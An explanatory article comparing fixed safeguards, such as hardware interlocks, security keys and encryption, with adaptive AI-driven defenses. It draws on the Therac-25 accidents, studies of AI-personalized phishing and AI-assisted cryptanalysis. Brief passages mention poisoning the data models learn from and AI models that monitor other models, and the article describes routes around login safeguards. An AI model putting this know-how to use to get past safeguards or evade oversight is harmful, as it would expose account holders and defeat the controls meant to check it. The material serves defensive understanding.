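# Fixed safeguards and adaptive AI-driven defenses in AI safety

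## What makes a safeguard fixed or adaptive

AI safety is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm, either through their own behavior or through people's misuse of them. Much of the practical work involves safeguards, which are controls that stop a harmful action, slow it down or alert someone to it. Some safeguards are simple, such as keeping a computer off any network so that no program running on it can send data over one. Others are AI systems themselves, such as a classifier (a trained model that sorts text into allowed and disallowed) that developers retrain each time someone finds a way past it.

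A fixed safeguard is a control whose rule does not change in response to what an attacker does. An adaptive defense changes in response to attacks, by retraining, searching or assessing each case afresh. Many fixed safeguards are also barriers, which block a path or an action regardless of anyone's intent. Examples include a missing network connection and a daily cap on how much data may leave a machine.

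AI now helps attackers as well as defenders. If attackers become more capable every few months, a filter that reads messages may have to improve as quickly. It is much less obvious that a physical safeguard, such as leaving out a network cable, has to improve too, because it involves no decision for an attacker to manipulate.

### Change, content and size

Three separate questions apply to any safeguard: whether its rule changes, whether it has to understand the content it handles, and whether it is simple enough for someone to check completely. These are easily confused because, in ordinary use, "fixed" often suggests simple and mindless, and "adaptive" suggests intelligent.

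A neural classifier is fixed once its developers stop training it, because the same input always gets the same output. But its rule consists of millions or billions of numbers, and nobody can read them and predict how the classifier will treat a new sentence. A firewall compares the address and port number on each packet of network traffic with a list, and ignores the packet's contents. An administrator can read a short list from top to bottom, but administrators also keep revising it, often because of an attack. A firewall and the people who run it therefore form a slow adaptive defense.

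| Safeguard | Does the rule change with attacks? | Does it have to understand content? | Can someone check it completely? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No network connection | No | No | Yes |
| Firewall with a short list | Only when people edit it | No | Yes |
| Frozen neural classifier | No | Yes | No |
| Classifier retrained on new attacks | Yes | Yes | No |
| AI model that monitors another model | It judges each case afresh | Yes | No |

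Some safeguards are harder to classify. A rule that locks an account after ten wrong passwords produces a list of blocked accounts that grows with every attack. But the rule itself stays the same, and an engineer can work out in advance everything it could do, so it makes more sense to call it fixed. An AI monitor's weights may be as frozen as any classifier's, but it assesses each new situation as it arises, so it counts as adaptive.

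Each property has its own drawback. A rule that changes can catch up with a new attack, but attackers can also target the process that changes it. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, cites work showing that attackers can poison the web-scale data from which models learn at modest cost. A safeguard that understands content can separate a harmful request from a harmless one of the same form, which no firewall can do, but it can also misread a request. A safeguard too large to check may work very well, but nobody can vouch for it on untested inputs.

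### Design principles from the 1970s

Engineers met most of these trade-offs when several people first began to share one computer. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) sets out eight design principles for mechanisms that control who may read or change information. The paper treats security as a negative requirement, because designers must show that a system permits no unauthorized act. To do so, they would have to anticipate every possible threat, and no method existed for building a large system without flaws. Saltzer and Schroeder meant the principles to make flaws fewer and less serious, and offered them more as warnings than as rules.

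Economy of mechanism is the principle that designers should keep a protection mechanism as small and simple as possible. Unlike an addition error in a payroll program, an access path wrongly left open will not show up in ordinary use, because ordinary users do not try improper paths. Finding it requires inspecting the mechanism line by line, which people can do only if the mechanism is small.

Complete mediation requires a check on every access to every object, including when a system is starting up, recovering from a crash, shutting down or undergoing maintenance. In practice, barriers nearly always have exceptions, which are permitted paths through them, such as an update server, a USB stick or an account-recovery page. Complete mediation requires the same checks on these paths as on the main route.

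Least privilege gives every program and user only the access their job requires. It limits what attackers can do once they get in, but does not keep them out. Because it does not depend on recognizing an attack, it works the same way regardless of the attacker's skill.

Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults also bears on the choice between barriers and learned filters. It holds that systems should refuse access unless a rule grants it. A mistake in a list of permissions usually causes a refusal, and the person refused complains, but a mistake in a list of prohibitions allows access and may go unnoticed for years. A classifier trained to spot harmful text works like a list of prohibitions, because it lets through whatever it fails to recognize.

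Saltzer and Schroeder also wrote that letting programs change access rights while the system runs adds a great deal of complexity. To learn whether a user named O'Hara can reach a file, one must check whether O'Hara may change the file's permissions, then whether O'Hara may change who may change them, and so on. Saltzer and Schroeder left protection based on content, such as a rule that reveals only salaries under $15,000, to research projects, partly because a user might infer the hidden salaries from statistics and indexes.

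Saltzer and Schroeder also borrowed the idea of a work factor from physical security. It compares the effort needed to defeat a mechanism with the attacker's resources. Four-letter passwords allow 26⁴ = 456,976 possibilities. That may be plenty against a person typing guesses at a terminal, but a machine that tries a million a second gets through them all in under half a second. The work factor gives a margin, which is how much more capable an attacker would have to become before the barrier fails. But Saltzer and Schroeder saw that it can't be calculated for many mechanisms. When a systematic attack is logically impossible, the attacker has to wait for a hardware fault or look for a mistake in the implementation, and nobody can reliably say how long that takes.

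### The reference monitor

Three years earlier, a panel working for the US Air Force had turned similar ideas into a test that a mechanism can pass or fail. The Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one machine, so the panel had to assume that a legitimate user might be hostile. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, proposed a reference monitor, a component that checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what that program's user may do. Any working version must be tamper-proof, the system must invoke it on every attempt, and it must be small enough for analysts to examine and test completely. Otherwise there is no basis for believing that it meets the first two requirements.

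Anderson applied this test to GCOS III, a commercial Honeywell operating system of the day. Its hardware had a register that confined each user's program to its own area of memory, much like a reference monitor, but most of the operating system ran in a state that switched this check off, so the check was not always invoked. If the operating system itself is counted as the monitor, it had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyze completely. The system was also open to tampering, since a number of penetration exercises against it had already succeeded.

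A frozen classifier passes only part of the same test. Engineers can protect its weights from tampering and route every message through it, but they cannot examine it completely, so it fails the size requirement however well it scores in trials.

Anderson considered trials a poor substitute. The Air Force already had "tiger teams" that tried to break into computers, and every known attempt had succeeded. But Anderson argued that even if a team failed, the system's security would still be unknown, because the result depended so much on who was on the team. The same objection applies to automated red-teaming, the use of AI to attack one's own safeguards. AI can search far more widely than a few hired experts, so a failed search is better evidence than it was in 1972, but it is still not a complete check.

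### Accidents and attackers

Anderson attributed the weakness of commercial systems to their designers' assumption of a friendly environment in which violations happen by mistake. The designers therefore built controls that contained accidents and errors. Saltzer and Schroeder also distinguished preventing mistakes from providing security. They wrote that a system with many mistake-prevention features may ensure that any breach was probably deliberate, but that it would be wrong to claim that the system provides security.

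The best-known comparison between a simple physical safeguard and a software one concerns accidents. In the 1970s Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) and a French company, CGR, built radiation therapy machines for treating cancer. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) traces one of them, the Therac-20, to an older machine that clinics had used without a computer. The Therac-20 kept that machine's hardware interlocks, which physically prevent operation unless conditions are safe, and its computer only added convenience. For its successor, the Therac-25, AECL reused some of the old software and decided not to duplicate all the interlocks, relying on the computer to monitor the hardware. Hospitals installed eleven Therac-25s, and six patients received massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987.

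Two of the six were in Tyler, Texas. An operator typed "x" for X-ray where she meant "e" for electron, and quickly corrected it. If an operator edited fast enough, part of the software missed the change, and the machine set itself up partly for one mode and partly for the other. The first patient was prescribed 180 rads. Later simulations put the dose at 16,500 to 25,000 rads, delivered in under a second to about a centimeter of tissue. The patient died five months later. A second patient, treated three weeks after the first, died within a month.

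Frank Borger, the physicist at a University of Chicago center where students were learning on a Therac-20, had noticed that fuses blew and breakers tripped whenever a new class arrived, sometimes three times a week, and that the problem then stopped for months. After hearing about the software error at Tyler, Borger experimented and traced the blown fuses to the same error, which the students were triggering with what Leveson and Turner call "creative methods of editing". The error was only a nuisance on this older machine because independent circuits monitored the electron beam's scanning and prevented the beam from turning on.

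This is unusually good evidence for a simple barrier. The same bug ran on both machines, operators triggered it on both, and patients died on only one. The circuits worked without anyone having to understand the software or know about the bug, which went undiscovered for years. The comparison is not a controlled experiment, because the two machines shared only part of their software and differed in much of their design. The circuits also helped only because their designers had happened to guard the quantity that went wrong. Leveson and Turner warn against blaming a single cause, and they list poor software practice and slow reporting among the others. But they regard the general lesson as firm, since in complex software "there will always be another bug". Three decades later, Leveson (2017) found in *The Therac-25* that designers of aircraft, power plants and medical devices were still often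 replacing hardware interlocks with software, or putting the remaining ones under software control.

The comparison provides almost no evidence about intelligent attackers, as an episode from Tyler shows. The hospital had treated more than 500 patients over two years before the first accident. Once its physicist, Fritz Hager, had worked out with the operator that fast editing triggered the fault, he could, with some practice, produce it at will. The bug had not changed, but a rare coincidence had become nearly certain for someone who knew about it and wanted it to happen. The Chicago students were not trying to hurt anyone. An attacker would have looked for a fault that the circuits did not cover, or gone after the circuits themselves. A low accident rate is therefore little evidence of resistance to attack. Whether the Therac-20's interlocks would have withstood sabotage depends on how open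 they were to tampering and exceptions, which the blown fuses do not show.

### How layers multiply

The Therac-20 had two layers of protection, software and circuits, and was safe because they did not fail together. Engineers call this strategy defense in depth: use several safeguards, so that an attack must pass all of them. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) recommends it for AI, with layers that are "independent and overlapping". The report also mentions the strategy's nickname, the Swiss cheese model, in which each layer is a slice with holes and harm gets through only where the holes line up. The protection depends almost entirely on the layers being independent.

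Suppose two filters each let through 1 attack in 100. If they fail independently, both miss an attack 0.01 × 0.01 of the time, or 1 in 10,000. If a single flaw defeats both, the pair still lets through 1 in 100, so the second filter adds no protection. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) give the example of ten safety techniques that each fail one time in ten. If their failures are independent, all ten fail together one time in ten billion. If their failures are perfectly correlated, all ten fail together one time in ten, which is worse than a single technique that fails one time in a hundred. Dung and Mai also compared seven methods of training AI systems to behave safely and tentatively concluded, from theory alone, that many of the conditions that would make one method fail would also make others fail.

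Real layers usually fall somewhere between the extremes, and the algebra for that is short. Let b(x) be the chance that one layer fails on case x, and t(x) the chance that the other does. If chance alone separates their verdicts on any given case, the share of cases that defeats both is

average of b × average of t + covariance of b and t.

Building on work from the 1980s, Ghanem uses this formula for an AI model that writes code and another that checks it, but it also holds for two filters in a row. The covariance is positive when the same cases are hard for both layers. Suppose 2 attacks in 100 are hard to catch, and each filter lets through half of those and none of the others. Each filter alone still passes 1 in 100. Together they pass 0.02 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.005, or 1 in 200, which is fifty times the rate if the filters failed independently. These rates are averages over all the attacks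 that arrive, so an attacker who discovers which kind is hard to catch will send only that kind, and 1 in 4 will get through.

Shared difficulty of this sort is common in practice. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson describe an experiment in which 27 students at two universities each wrote the same missile-defense program without consulting one another. The programs were individually very reliable, but two or more failed together on 1,255 of a million random tests. If the failures had been independent, about 126 such tests would have been expected. Although they worked separately, the students had made the same subtle mistakes in geometry.

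Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI models as the programmers. They varied the model, the surrounding software and the programming language, and 48 programs passed the entrance test. On a million new cases, they found 429 joint failures, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Most of the failing programs shared one error, computing the wrong kind of circle around three points. When every possible trio of programs voted, average failures per million fell from 387 to 131. But a single very faulty program accounted for 218 of the 387, and voting is very good at overruling one bad program. It can't correct an error that two of the three share, and the worst trios still failed 419 times. Voting is therefore reasonably useful for random inputs, but an attacker would target the shared error.

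The number of attempts matters as much as the success rate per attempt. If each attempt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, someone who makes 10,000 independent attempts has a chance of 1 − 0.9999^10,000, or about 63%, of succeeding at least once. If one flaw defeats both filters, a hundred attempts give about the same chance. Software can make many attempts quickly, so a safeguard with a low failure rate per attempt may still give poor protection over a week. An attacker who learns from failures will do better than 63%. Repetition doesn't help against a barrier that always responds in the same way. For example, if a cable is absent, no number of attempts will send data through it.

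The failure rates themselves can also be unjustified. AECL's 1983 safety analysis of the Therac-25 put the chance of the computer selecting the wrong energy at 10⁻¹¹, without justification, and Leveson and Turner found that the analysis had left out software errors. After an overdose in 1985, the company modified the machines and told users that the hazard rate had improved by at least five orders of magnitude. A modified machine overdosed a patient that December. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that when the required failure rates are extremely low, no experiment can justify the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. Multiplying the failure rates of several layers to get a combined rate depends on that assumption.

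Some conclude that one very strong layer may be more useful than several ordinary ones. OscarD (2025), in *When is defense in depth unhelpful?*, argues that an intelligent adversary can probe each layer for its weakest point, that a capable enough attacker can pass any number of weak layers with little extra effort, and that each added layer brings complexity that can hide mistakes, which is the economy of mechanism argument again. A commenter with a background in safety engineering objected that nobody in that field treats extra layers as a reason to accept weaker ones; they add a second barrier because even a great one is imperfect. OscarD answered that budgets are limited, so the trade-off is real. Both seem right, and the disagreement shrinks when the layers differ in kind. A second AI filter trained on much the same data as the first is likely to have trouble with the same attacks, but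 there is no reason for a circuit that cuts the beam to fail in the same cases as the software. Ghanem makes the equivalent claim for code, arguing that deterministic checks and mathematical proofs do not share a learned model's blind spots for the classes of fault they cover. They offer no protection outside those classes, and a flawed program can pass all of them if the specification is wrong.

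## Security keys against phishing

In a phishing attack, someone sends a message that appears to come from a bank, an employer or a colleague, with a link to a copy of a login page that records whatever the reader types. Mail filters and staff training are meant to catch the fake message. A security key, a small device that plugs into a computer, never handles the message and responds only to the website's address. Both approaches defend against the same attacker, who can now have AI write the messages, so phishing allows a fairly direct comparison between them.

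### Recognizing fake messages

People can recognize phishing emails only if they differ noticeably from real mail, and AI is making the differences smaller. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam et al., 2026) tested this on about 7,700 employees of a German university. For employees with some public presence online, a program searched the web for their email addresses, and AI models used the results to write a short profile and a message to suit it, such as a conference invitation. These personalized messages had a click rate of 10.0%, compared with 4.1% for a generic message written by a person and 3.7% for a generic one written by AI. Each personalized email cost about $0.03. A researcher also wrote 100 personalized emails by hand, which had a click rate of 24.2% but took nearly 12 hours to write.

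Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing*, found no such gap between AI and human authors. Fully automated emails and emails by human experts both had a click rate of 54%, compared with 12% for a control message. These rates are very uncertain because the study had only 101 participants in four groups. Czybik and colleagues deliberately used ordinary open models with little tuning, and regard their 10% as a lower bound.

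Training seems to help against generic phishing. Two exercises at the same university in 2024 had click rates of 5.3% and 7.0%, and a similar generic message in the new study had 4.1%, although holidays and unused accounts may explain part of the fall. All staff had received a warning and training material a week before the first email, yet the personalized messages still had more than twice the click rate of the generic one. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) suggests that this is because personal emails seem less suspicious, as participants who rated 35 AI-written emails tended to be less suspicious of the more personal ones (correlation −0.49).

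Lowering the click rate also gives limited protection, because an attacker may need only one employee to click. If 50 people receive a message and each has an independent 10% chance of clicking, the chance of at least one click is 1 − 0.9^50, or 99.5%. Reducing each person's chance to 4% lowers the overall chance only to 87%.

The university experiment didn't test how well filters work, because the researchers had the spam filter let their messages through. A filter would still face much the same difficulty as the staff. It would have only one copy of a message written for one person to learn from, compared with many copies of a message sent to 100,000 people. Academics also receive real conference invitations from strangers, so a filter strict enough to stop the fake ones would produce many false positives (harmless cases that a defense blocks or flags).

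### How a key responds to a website

In *Security Keys* (2016), Lang, Czeskis and colleagues assume that most users will type their passwords into a convincing copy of a login page. They designed the key to protect the account anyway.

When a user registers a key with a website, the key generates a fresh pair of numbers. The website stores one of them, the public key. Only the device can use the other, the private key, and it ties the pair to the website's address. A later login then works as follows:

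1. The website sends the browser a challenge, which is a new random number, and a label for the pair that the user registered.
2. The browser adds the address of the site it is actually connected to, and passes all this to the key.
3. The key checks whether the pair belongs to that address. If it doesn't, the key returns an error and signs nothing.
4. If it does, the user touches the key, which uses the private key to compute a signature on the challenge.
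5. The website checks the signature against the public key it stored. The signature fits only this challenge, so a recorded copy is useless later.

Suppose a user arrives at bamk.com, an example from Lang and colleagues, and believes it is the bank. The attacker can get a genuine challenge from the real bank and pass it along, but the browser reports bamk.com, the key pair belongs to a different address, and the login stops at step 3. If the bank relied on codes sent by text message, the attack could succeed, because the user would type the code into the fake page. With a key there is no code to type. A more persuasive message doesn't change this, because step 3 doesn't depend on what the user believes. Schneier's *On Security Tokens* quotes Google's Mark Risher as saying that "the *site* has to prove itself to the key".

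The key is therefore a fixed safeguard that compares addresses and does not analyze content. The version that Lang and colleagues built for a smart card has about 1,500 lines of code, few enough for an analyst to read in full. But the key gets the address from the browser, a far larger program that nobody can check completely. The current standard, W3C's *Web Authentication* (2026), states that browsers and keys enforce the restriction jointly. If malicious software controls the user's computer, the guarantee no longer holds.

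A passkey works the same way but does not need a separate device. A phone or laptop holds the private key, and the owner unlocks it with a PIN, a fingerprint or a face scan.

### Google's evidence from 2017 to 2019

Doerfler, Marincenko and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Login Challenges as a Defense Against Account Takeover*, measured what happens after an attacker has a password. Google's system was an adaptive defense. It assessed the risk of each login attempt and demanded extra proof, called a challenge, only when it detected signs such as an unfamiliar country. The researchers identified attackers mostly by other means, then looked up which challenges they had received between February and May 2018 and whether they had passed. The data covered 300,000 challenges to bots trying leaked or guessed passwords, 50,867 to phishers, and 453 to attackers who had targeted 214 particular accounts.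 The margins in the table are percentage points at 95% confidence.

| Challenge | Bots stopped | Phishers stopped | Targeted attackers stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the last login location | 100% (±28) | 10% (±2) | Too few cases |
| Code by text message | 100% (±1) | 96% (±1) | 76% (±6) |
| Prompt on a phone | 100% (±1) | 99% (±1) | 90% (±9) |
| Security key | 100% (±25) | 100% (±28) | Both of two attempts |

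Almost any challenge stopped a bot. Phishers could often answer questions about the victim, probably because their fake pages had asked the victim first. Asking when the owner had opened the account stopped 91% of phishers, but largely because victims couldn't remember the date either. Only 13% of legitimate users passed that question when recovering an account. Doerfler and colleagues think prompts did better than text codes partly because a prompt shows the device and location behind the login, so the user can notice if something is wrong.

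The figures for security keys are weaker evidence than they look. Their wide margins of error suggest only about a dozen attempts by bots and a dozen by phishers. A true rate of 80% would fit the data, so the study alone doesn't show that keys are better than phone prompts. The data are consistent with keys stopping phishing, but the main reason to expect this is the way keys work.

Challenges also made it harder for users to log in. Only 48% of challenged logins from unfamiliar devices or networks succeeded within the same session, though 97% of users got in within a week. Google's *New research* (2019) describes an experiment in which 38% of users did not have their phone with them when challenged. Google said it did not challenge everyone because of this friction and the risk of locking users out.

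KrebsOnSecurity (2018), a security news site, reported that attackers had not successfully phished any of Google's 85,000 or more employees on their work accounts since early 2017, when the company began requiring security keys in place of passwords and one-time codes. A spokesperson said there had been "no reported or confirmed account takeovers". Google was reporting on itself, gave no comparison group or count of attempts, and could not include takeovers that nobody noticed. Still, its employees are attractive targets, so a year and a half without a known success is fairly strong evidence that the keys work.

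Unlike many barriers, the keys also made legitimate work easier, and they needed less support than the codes they replaced. Earlier in the rollout, Lang and colleagues found that 3% of logins with one-time codes failed, while none with keys did. Google spent more on hardware because it issued about two keys per employee, but its support staff estimated that the change saved thousands of hours a year.

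### Adoption by 2026

Official advice has since moved the same way. In April 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) announced that it would recommend passkeys wherever a service supports them. NCSC's *Passkeys are more secure than traditional ways to log in* calls every traditional combination of a password and a second step, including text codes, app codes and phone prompts, "inherently phishable". The NCSC considers large-scale attacks aimed directly at correctly implemented passkeys unlikely.

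Most people still log in without passkeys. *Passkey Authentications Double but Adoption Still Slow* (Muncaster, 2026) reports data from Dashlane, a password manager company. By mid-2026, 57% of its users had stored at least one passkey, up from 40% a year earlier, but passkeys accounted for only 28% of their logins at Google, 17% at Amazon and 8% at eBay. Password manager users probably adopt passkeys sooner than others, so the general rates may well be lower. One in four major apps and services didn't offer passkeys in June 2026, according to *Website shames companies for not offering passkeys* (SC Media, 2026). *The people who know passkeys best are still typing passwords* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a survey in which 87% of security professionals knew about passkeys, but 43% still logged in to work with passwords.

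Most services add the passkey but keep the password, though Yahoo Japan has set a deadline of spring 2027 for dropping it. Keeping the password limits the benefit because an attacker needs to get through only one of the login methods, the opposite of defense in depth. If an account accepts either a security key or a text code, and the attacker can choose, its protection against targeted attacks is that of the text code, about 76% per challenge in Google's data. Google's software reduced this problem by picking the strongest challenge the owner could be expected to pass and not offering a weaker type to someone who failed it.

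### Ways around the key

Account recovery is an exception that nearly every service needs, because people lose phones and forget passwords. In 2018 Google sometimes accepted weaker proof during recovery than at login, such as the account's creation date, though only for accounts without two-factor authentication. It compensated by asking several questions in a row and blocking risky devices. Recovery through a backup email address depends on the security of that second account. Phishers passed 8% of the challenges that sent a code to a backup address, and Doerfler and colleagues suspect that some already controlled the backup account.

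If a help desk can reset logins, an attacker can get around a security key by calling and persuading the staff to do so, even though a phishing email to the key's owner would fail. Attackers have used the telephone for years. KrebsOnSecurity reported in August 2020 that criminals were selling a service that combined phone calls to employees with custom fake websites to steal credentials for company networks.

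An attacker who steals a session doesn't need to log in. After a successful login, a website normally gives the browser a cookie, a small file that keeps the user logged in. W3C's passkey standard doesn't change this step. Lang and colleagues included attackers who steal cookies in their threat model, since a copied cookie may open the account from another computer for as long as it remains valid. The website doesn't check the security key again unless its designers require a new signature.

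Attackers can also use passkeys. Authsignal, which sells login software, quotes an NCSC prediction that intruders will increasingly register their own passkeys on accounts they have taken over, to keep access. Changing the password may then not lock the intruders out.

These routes support an objection in a reader's comment on the 2018 KrebsOnSecurity article, that keys merely push attackers toward malware and other methods. Brian Krebs, the site's author, agreed that keys don't stop every attack and asked whether that made them not worth using. The objection would be decisive only if the other methods were equally cheap. Phishing costs cents per target and works from anywhere, while phoning a help desk or infecting a particular computer usually takes more effort per victim. AI may reduce that difference, and none of these sources measures what share of attacks has shifted to other methods.

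None of the routes requires a key to sign for the wrong website, so in that sense they exploit the exceptions rather than a failure of the key. Attackers can still steal accounts this way, and designers can't just remove the exceptions. Even among Google users who had signed up for two-factor authentication, only 67% of security key challenges succeeded, and without a fallback many of the users who failed might have been locked out. An estimate of how well keys protect an account should therefore include its recovery process.

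Designers can make the exceptions more secure. With a spare key, someone who loses the first one still goes through the same check to log in, as Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of complete mediation requires. Passkeys that synchronize through a cloud account are convenient, but they give attackers another way in through that account. Singapore's national login service, Singpass, chose passkeys bound to a single device to avoid this risk, according to Computer Weekly's *Singpass to roll out passkeys in fight against phishing scams* (2026). Users who lose that device then depend more heavily on account recovery, which is another exception.

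Adaptive detection is still useful alongside security keys. Most logins don't yet use a key, and for those, Google's risk scoring protected 92% of the phished accounts that attackers tried to enter in the 2018 data. Similar systems can look for a session that suddenly continues from another country, a recovery request from an unfamiliar device or a newly registered passkey. They will sometimes be wrong, so asking for extra verification is often better than refusing access. Some frauds involve no login, such as an email that persuades an accountant to pay a false invoice, so a person or an automated system has to judge the message itself. BIFOLD, the Berlin institute where several of the phishing study's researchers work, also recommends planning for some accounts to be compromised, which is a reason to give each account only the privileges it needs.

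## Encryption as a fixed barrier

A security key protects an account only if nobody can work out its private key from the public key that the website stores. This protection and the privacy of most internet traffic both depend on cryptography. An encryption algorithm scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. It is a fixed safeguard because it applies the same published steps to every message.

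### A public method and a secret key

In 1883 the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Saltzer and Schroeder later adopted this as their principle of open design. A method that thousands of machines share is likely to leak eventually and is slow to replace. Two users can replace a leaked key in moments. Publishing the method also lets experts attack it before anyone depends on it.

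A key is a string of bits, each 0 or 1. If attackers have no better method than trying every key, each added bit doubles their work. The Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), the most widely used cipher of this kind, uses keys of 128, 192 or 256 bits. A 128-bit key has 2^128 possible values, or about 3.4 × 10^38. An attacker testing a trillion keys a second would need about 10^19 years to try them all, nearly a billion times the age of the universe.

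If AI made the attacker a million times faster, the search would still take about 10^13 years. Adding 20 bits to the key would be enough to restore the original margin, because 2^20 = 1,048,576. In practice the defender would switch to a 256-bit key, which makes AES run 14 rounds of scrambling instead of 10. This increases the defender's computation by about 40% and multiplies the attacker's by 2^128.

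This is why a fixed algorithm can withstand attackers far more capable than its designers. No mail filter can offset a millionfold improvement in phishing with so small a change. The margin is also easy to calculate, whereas Saltzer and Schroeder thought such a calculation impossible for many mechanisms. But the calculation assumes that the attacker has to try the keys one by one.

### Why RSA keys are longer

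AES is symmetric, meaning the sender and receiver share one secret key. Strangers on the internet start without a shared key, so they use public-key cryptography to agree on one and to sign messages. The best-known public-key method is RSA, which Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman devised in 1977. An RSA public key contains a large number N, the product of two secret primes, and anyone who finds the primes can compute the private key.

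Attackers don't have to try every possible prime. The fastest public method for numbers of this size, the general number field sieve, takes work that grows roughly as

exp(1.923 × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3)).

The exponent grows much more slowly than the key length, so each added bit multiplies the work of breaking the key by far less than two. Cook, in *New RSA number factored*, calculates that an 862-bit RSA key is only about as strong as a 74-bit symmetric key. The other rough figures below come from the same kind of calculation.

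| RSA key length | Public status | Comparable symmetric key | Work relative to 896 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 829 bits | Record in 2020 | 72 bits | 0.15 |
| 862 bits | Record on September 3, 2026 | 74 bits | 0.4 |
| 896 bits | Record on September 19, 2026 | 75 bits | 1 |
| 1024 bits | Obsolete, still in some old systems | 80 bits | 30 |
| 2048 bits | Common standard | 110 bits | 35 billion |
| 3072 bits | Higher-security choice | 132 bits | 10^17 |

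By this formula, a 2048-bit RSA key would need about 920 more bits to offset a millionfold faster attacker, compared with 20 for AES. RSA still has a large margin, but that margin depends on nobody finding a better way to factor.

### Slow erosion in 2026

The two September records are examples of gradual progress. Eric Lu, of the AI company Cognition, factored the 862-bit number, and 16 days later Stephen Weis, of the AI company Anthropic, factored the 896-bit one. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) describes how Weis used Anthropic's model Claude and idle graphics processors. AI coding agents had adapted existing factoring software to run on these chips. The anonymous tracking site *Is RSA broken?* (2026) calls the year's records "faster engineering, not a math break".

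Scientific American reported that Lu gave very few details at first, but they are hardly needed to verify a factorization. *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) lists the two primes, which anyone can multiply to check the result.

By the formula, factoring an 896-bit key takes only about seven times as much work as factoring an 829-bit one, a difference of less than three bits in a symmetric key. That is modest progress after six years of faster hardware. The records are more worrying for 1024-bit keys, which would take only about 30 times as much work to factor as the latest record. Weis thinks many organizations with large fleets of these processors could now break them. *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that in November, AI agents at the company, working with cryptographers, found two methods that take less work than before, one to factor such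 keys and another to forge signatures made with them. Neither method threatens keys of 2048 bits or more.

Standards bodies had planned for this, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) stopped allowing federal agencies to sign with 1024-bit keys after 2013, well over a decade before these results. An attacker with a million times the computing power used for the September record would still need about 35,000 times more to factor a 2048-bit key in the same time.

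Attacks on reduced versions of AES have similarly improved a little. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that researchers used Claude Mythos Preview to find a better attack on a version of AES with fewer rounds. That version had seven rounds instead of the ten in AES-128, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES*. Human Progress' *ai model finds new flaws in weakened encryption* reports that the new attack was 200 to 1,000 times faster than earlier ones, which is equivalent to shortening the key by eight to ten bits. Cryptographers study reduced versions to see how far attacks have come. The attack does not affect the full cipher, whose three additional rounds are part of its security margin.

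### A new mathematical idea

Anthropic's other result in July was an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a signature scheme that NIST was considering as a future standard. Claude found it in about 60 hours of work. Green (2026), in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results*, says the attack runs in a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme, so anyone can run the code to check whether it recovers keys. Subtler speed-ups like the AES one are harder to verify. A computer can check a formal proof, but an expert may still have to confirm that it proves the right theorem. No production system used HAWK, so the discovery did little harm.

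On December 5, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. While testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name the algorithms and withheld the methods. According to the statement, the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, where they "have always existed".

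Engineers had calculated their margin from the best attack they knew, but a better attack had always been possible, so the algorithms themselves had not become weaker. When the margin erodes gradually, engineers get some warning from public records and can use longer keys to restore the margin. But a new idea can remove much of the margin at once for everyone who uses the algorithm, and outsiders may not learn of it until the discoverer tells them.

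The size of the lost margin isn't public. An idea that cut an attack from 2^128 steps to 2^80 would reduce the work by a factor of about 280 trillion, but the attack would still be so expensive that few organizations could run it. The official statements are consistent with a reduction like this but don't establish it.

The companies had reported their findings to the US government, which responded first. On December 2 the National Security Agency (NSA) urged owners, operators and suppliers of the most sensitive government systems to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, public-key methods designed to withstand both quantum and ordinary computers. The NSA and two other US agencies also told the public that the advances posed no "immediate and widespread threat".

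Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that Britain's NCSC confirmed the discovery the next day. Ollie Whitehouse, the agency's chief technology officer, called the discovery new and valid but saw no immediate threat and did not expect criminals to be able to exploit it. The agency kept its existing timetable, under which organizations should migrate their highest-priority systems by the end of 2030, and Whitehouse said these deadlines "aren't optional".

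### What is reported not to be broken

Anthropic and OpenAI say the findings do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which rely on different mathematics. RSA with 2048-bit keys also appears to be unbroken. bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (2026) relays a Financial Times report saying so, based on two people familiar with the matter. Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, was more cautious after a briefing. Tsai's *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (2026) quotes his warning about "anything that uses RSA or Elliptic Curve cryptography".

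Elliptic curves are the main alternative to RSA for public-key cryptography. The best public attack on a 256-bit curve takes about 2^128 steps, so these curves give strong protection with short keys. Most web connections and many security keys use them. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, infers that 256-bit curves are "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". The NSA told operators to check for a list of algorithms that includes the common 256-bit curves but not RSA or the larger curve P-384, and it accepts those two as temporary choices where post-quantum signatures aren't ready.

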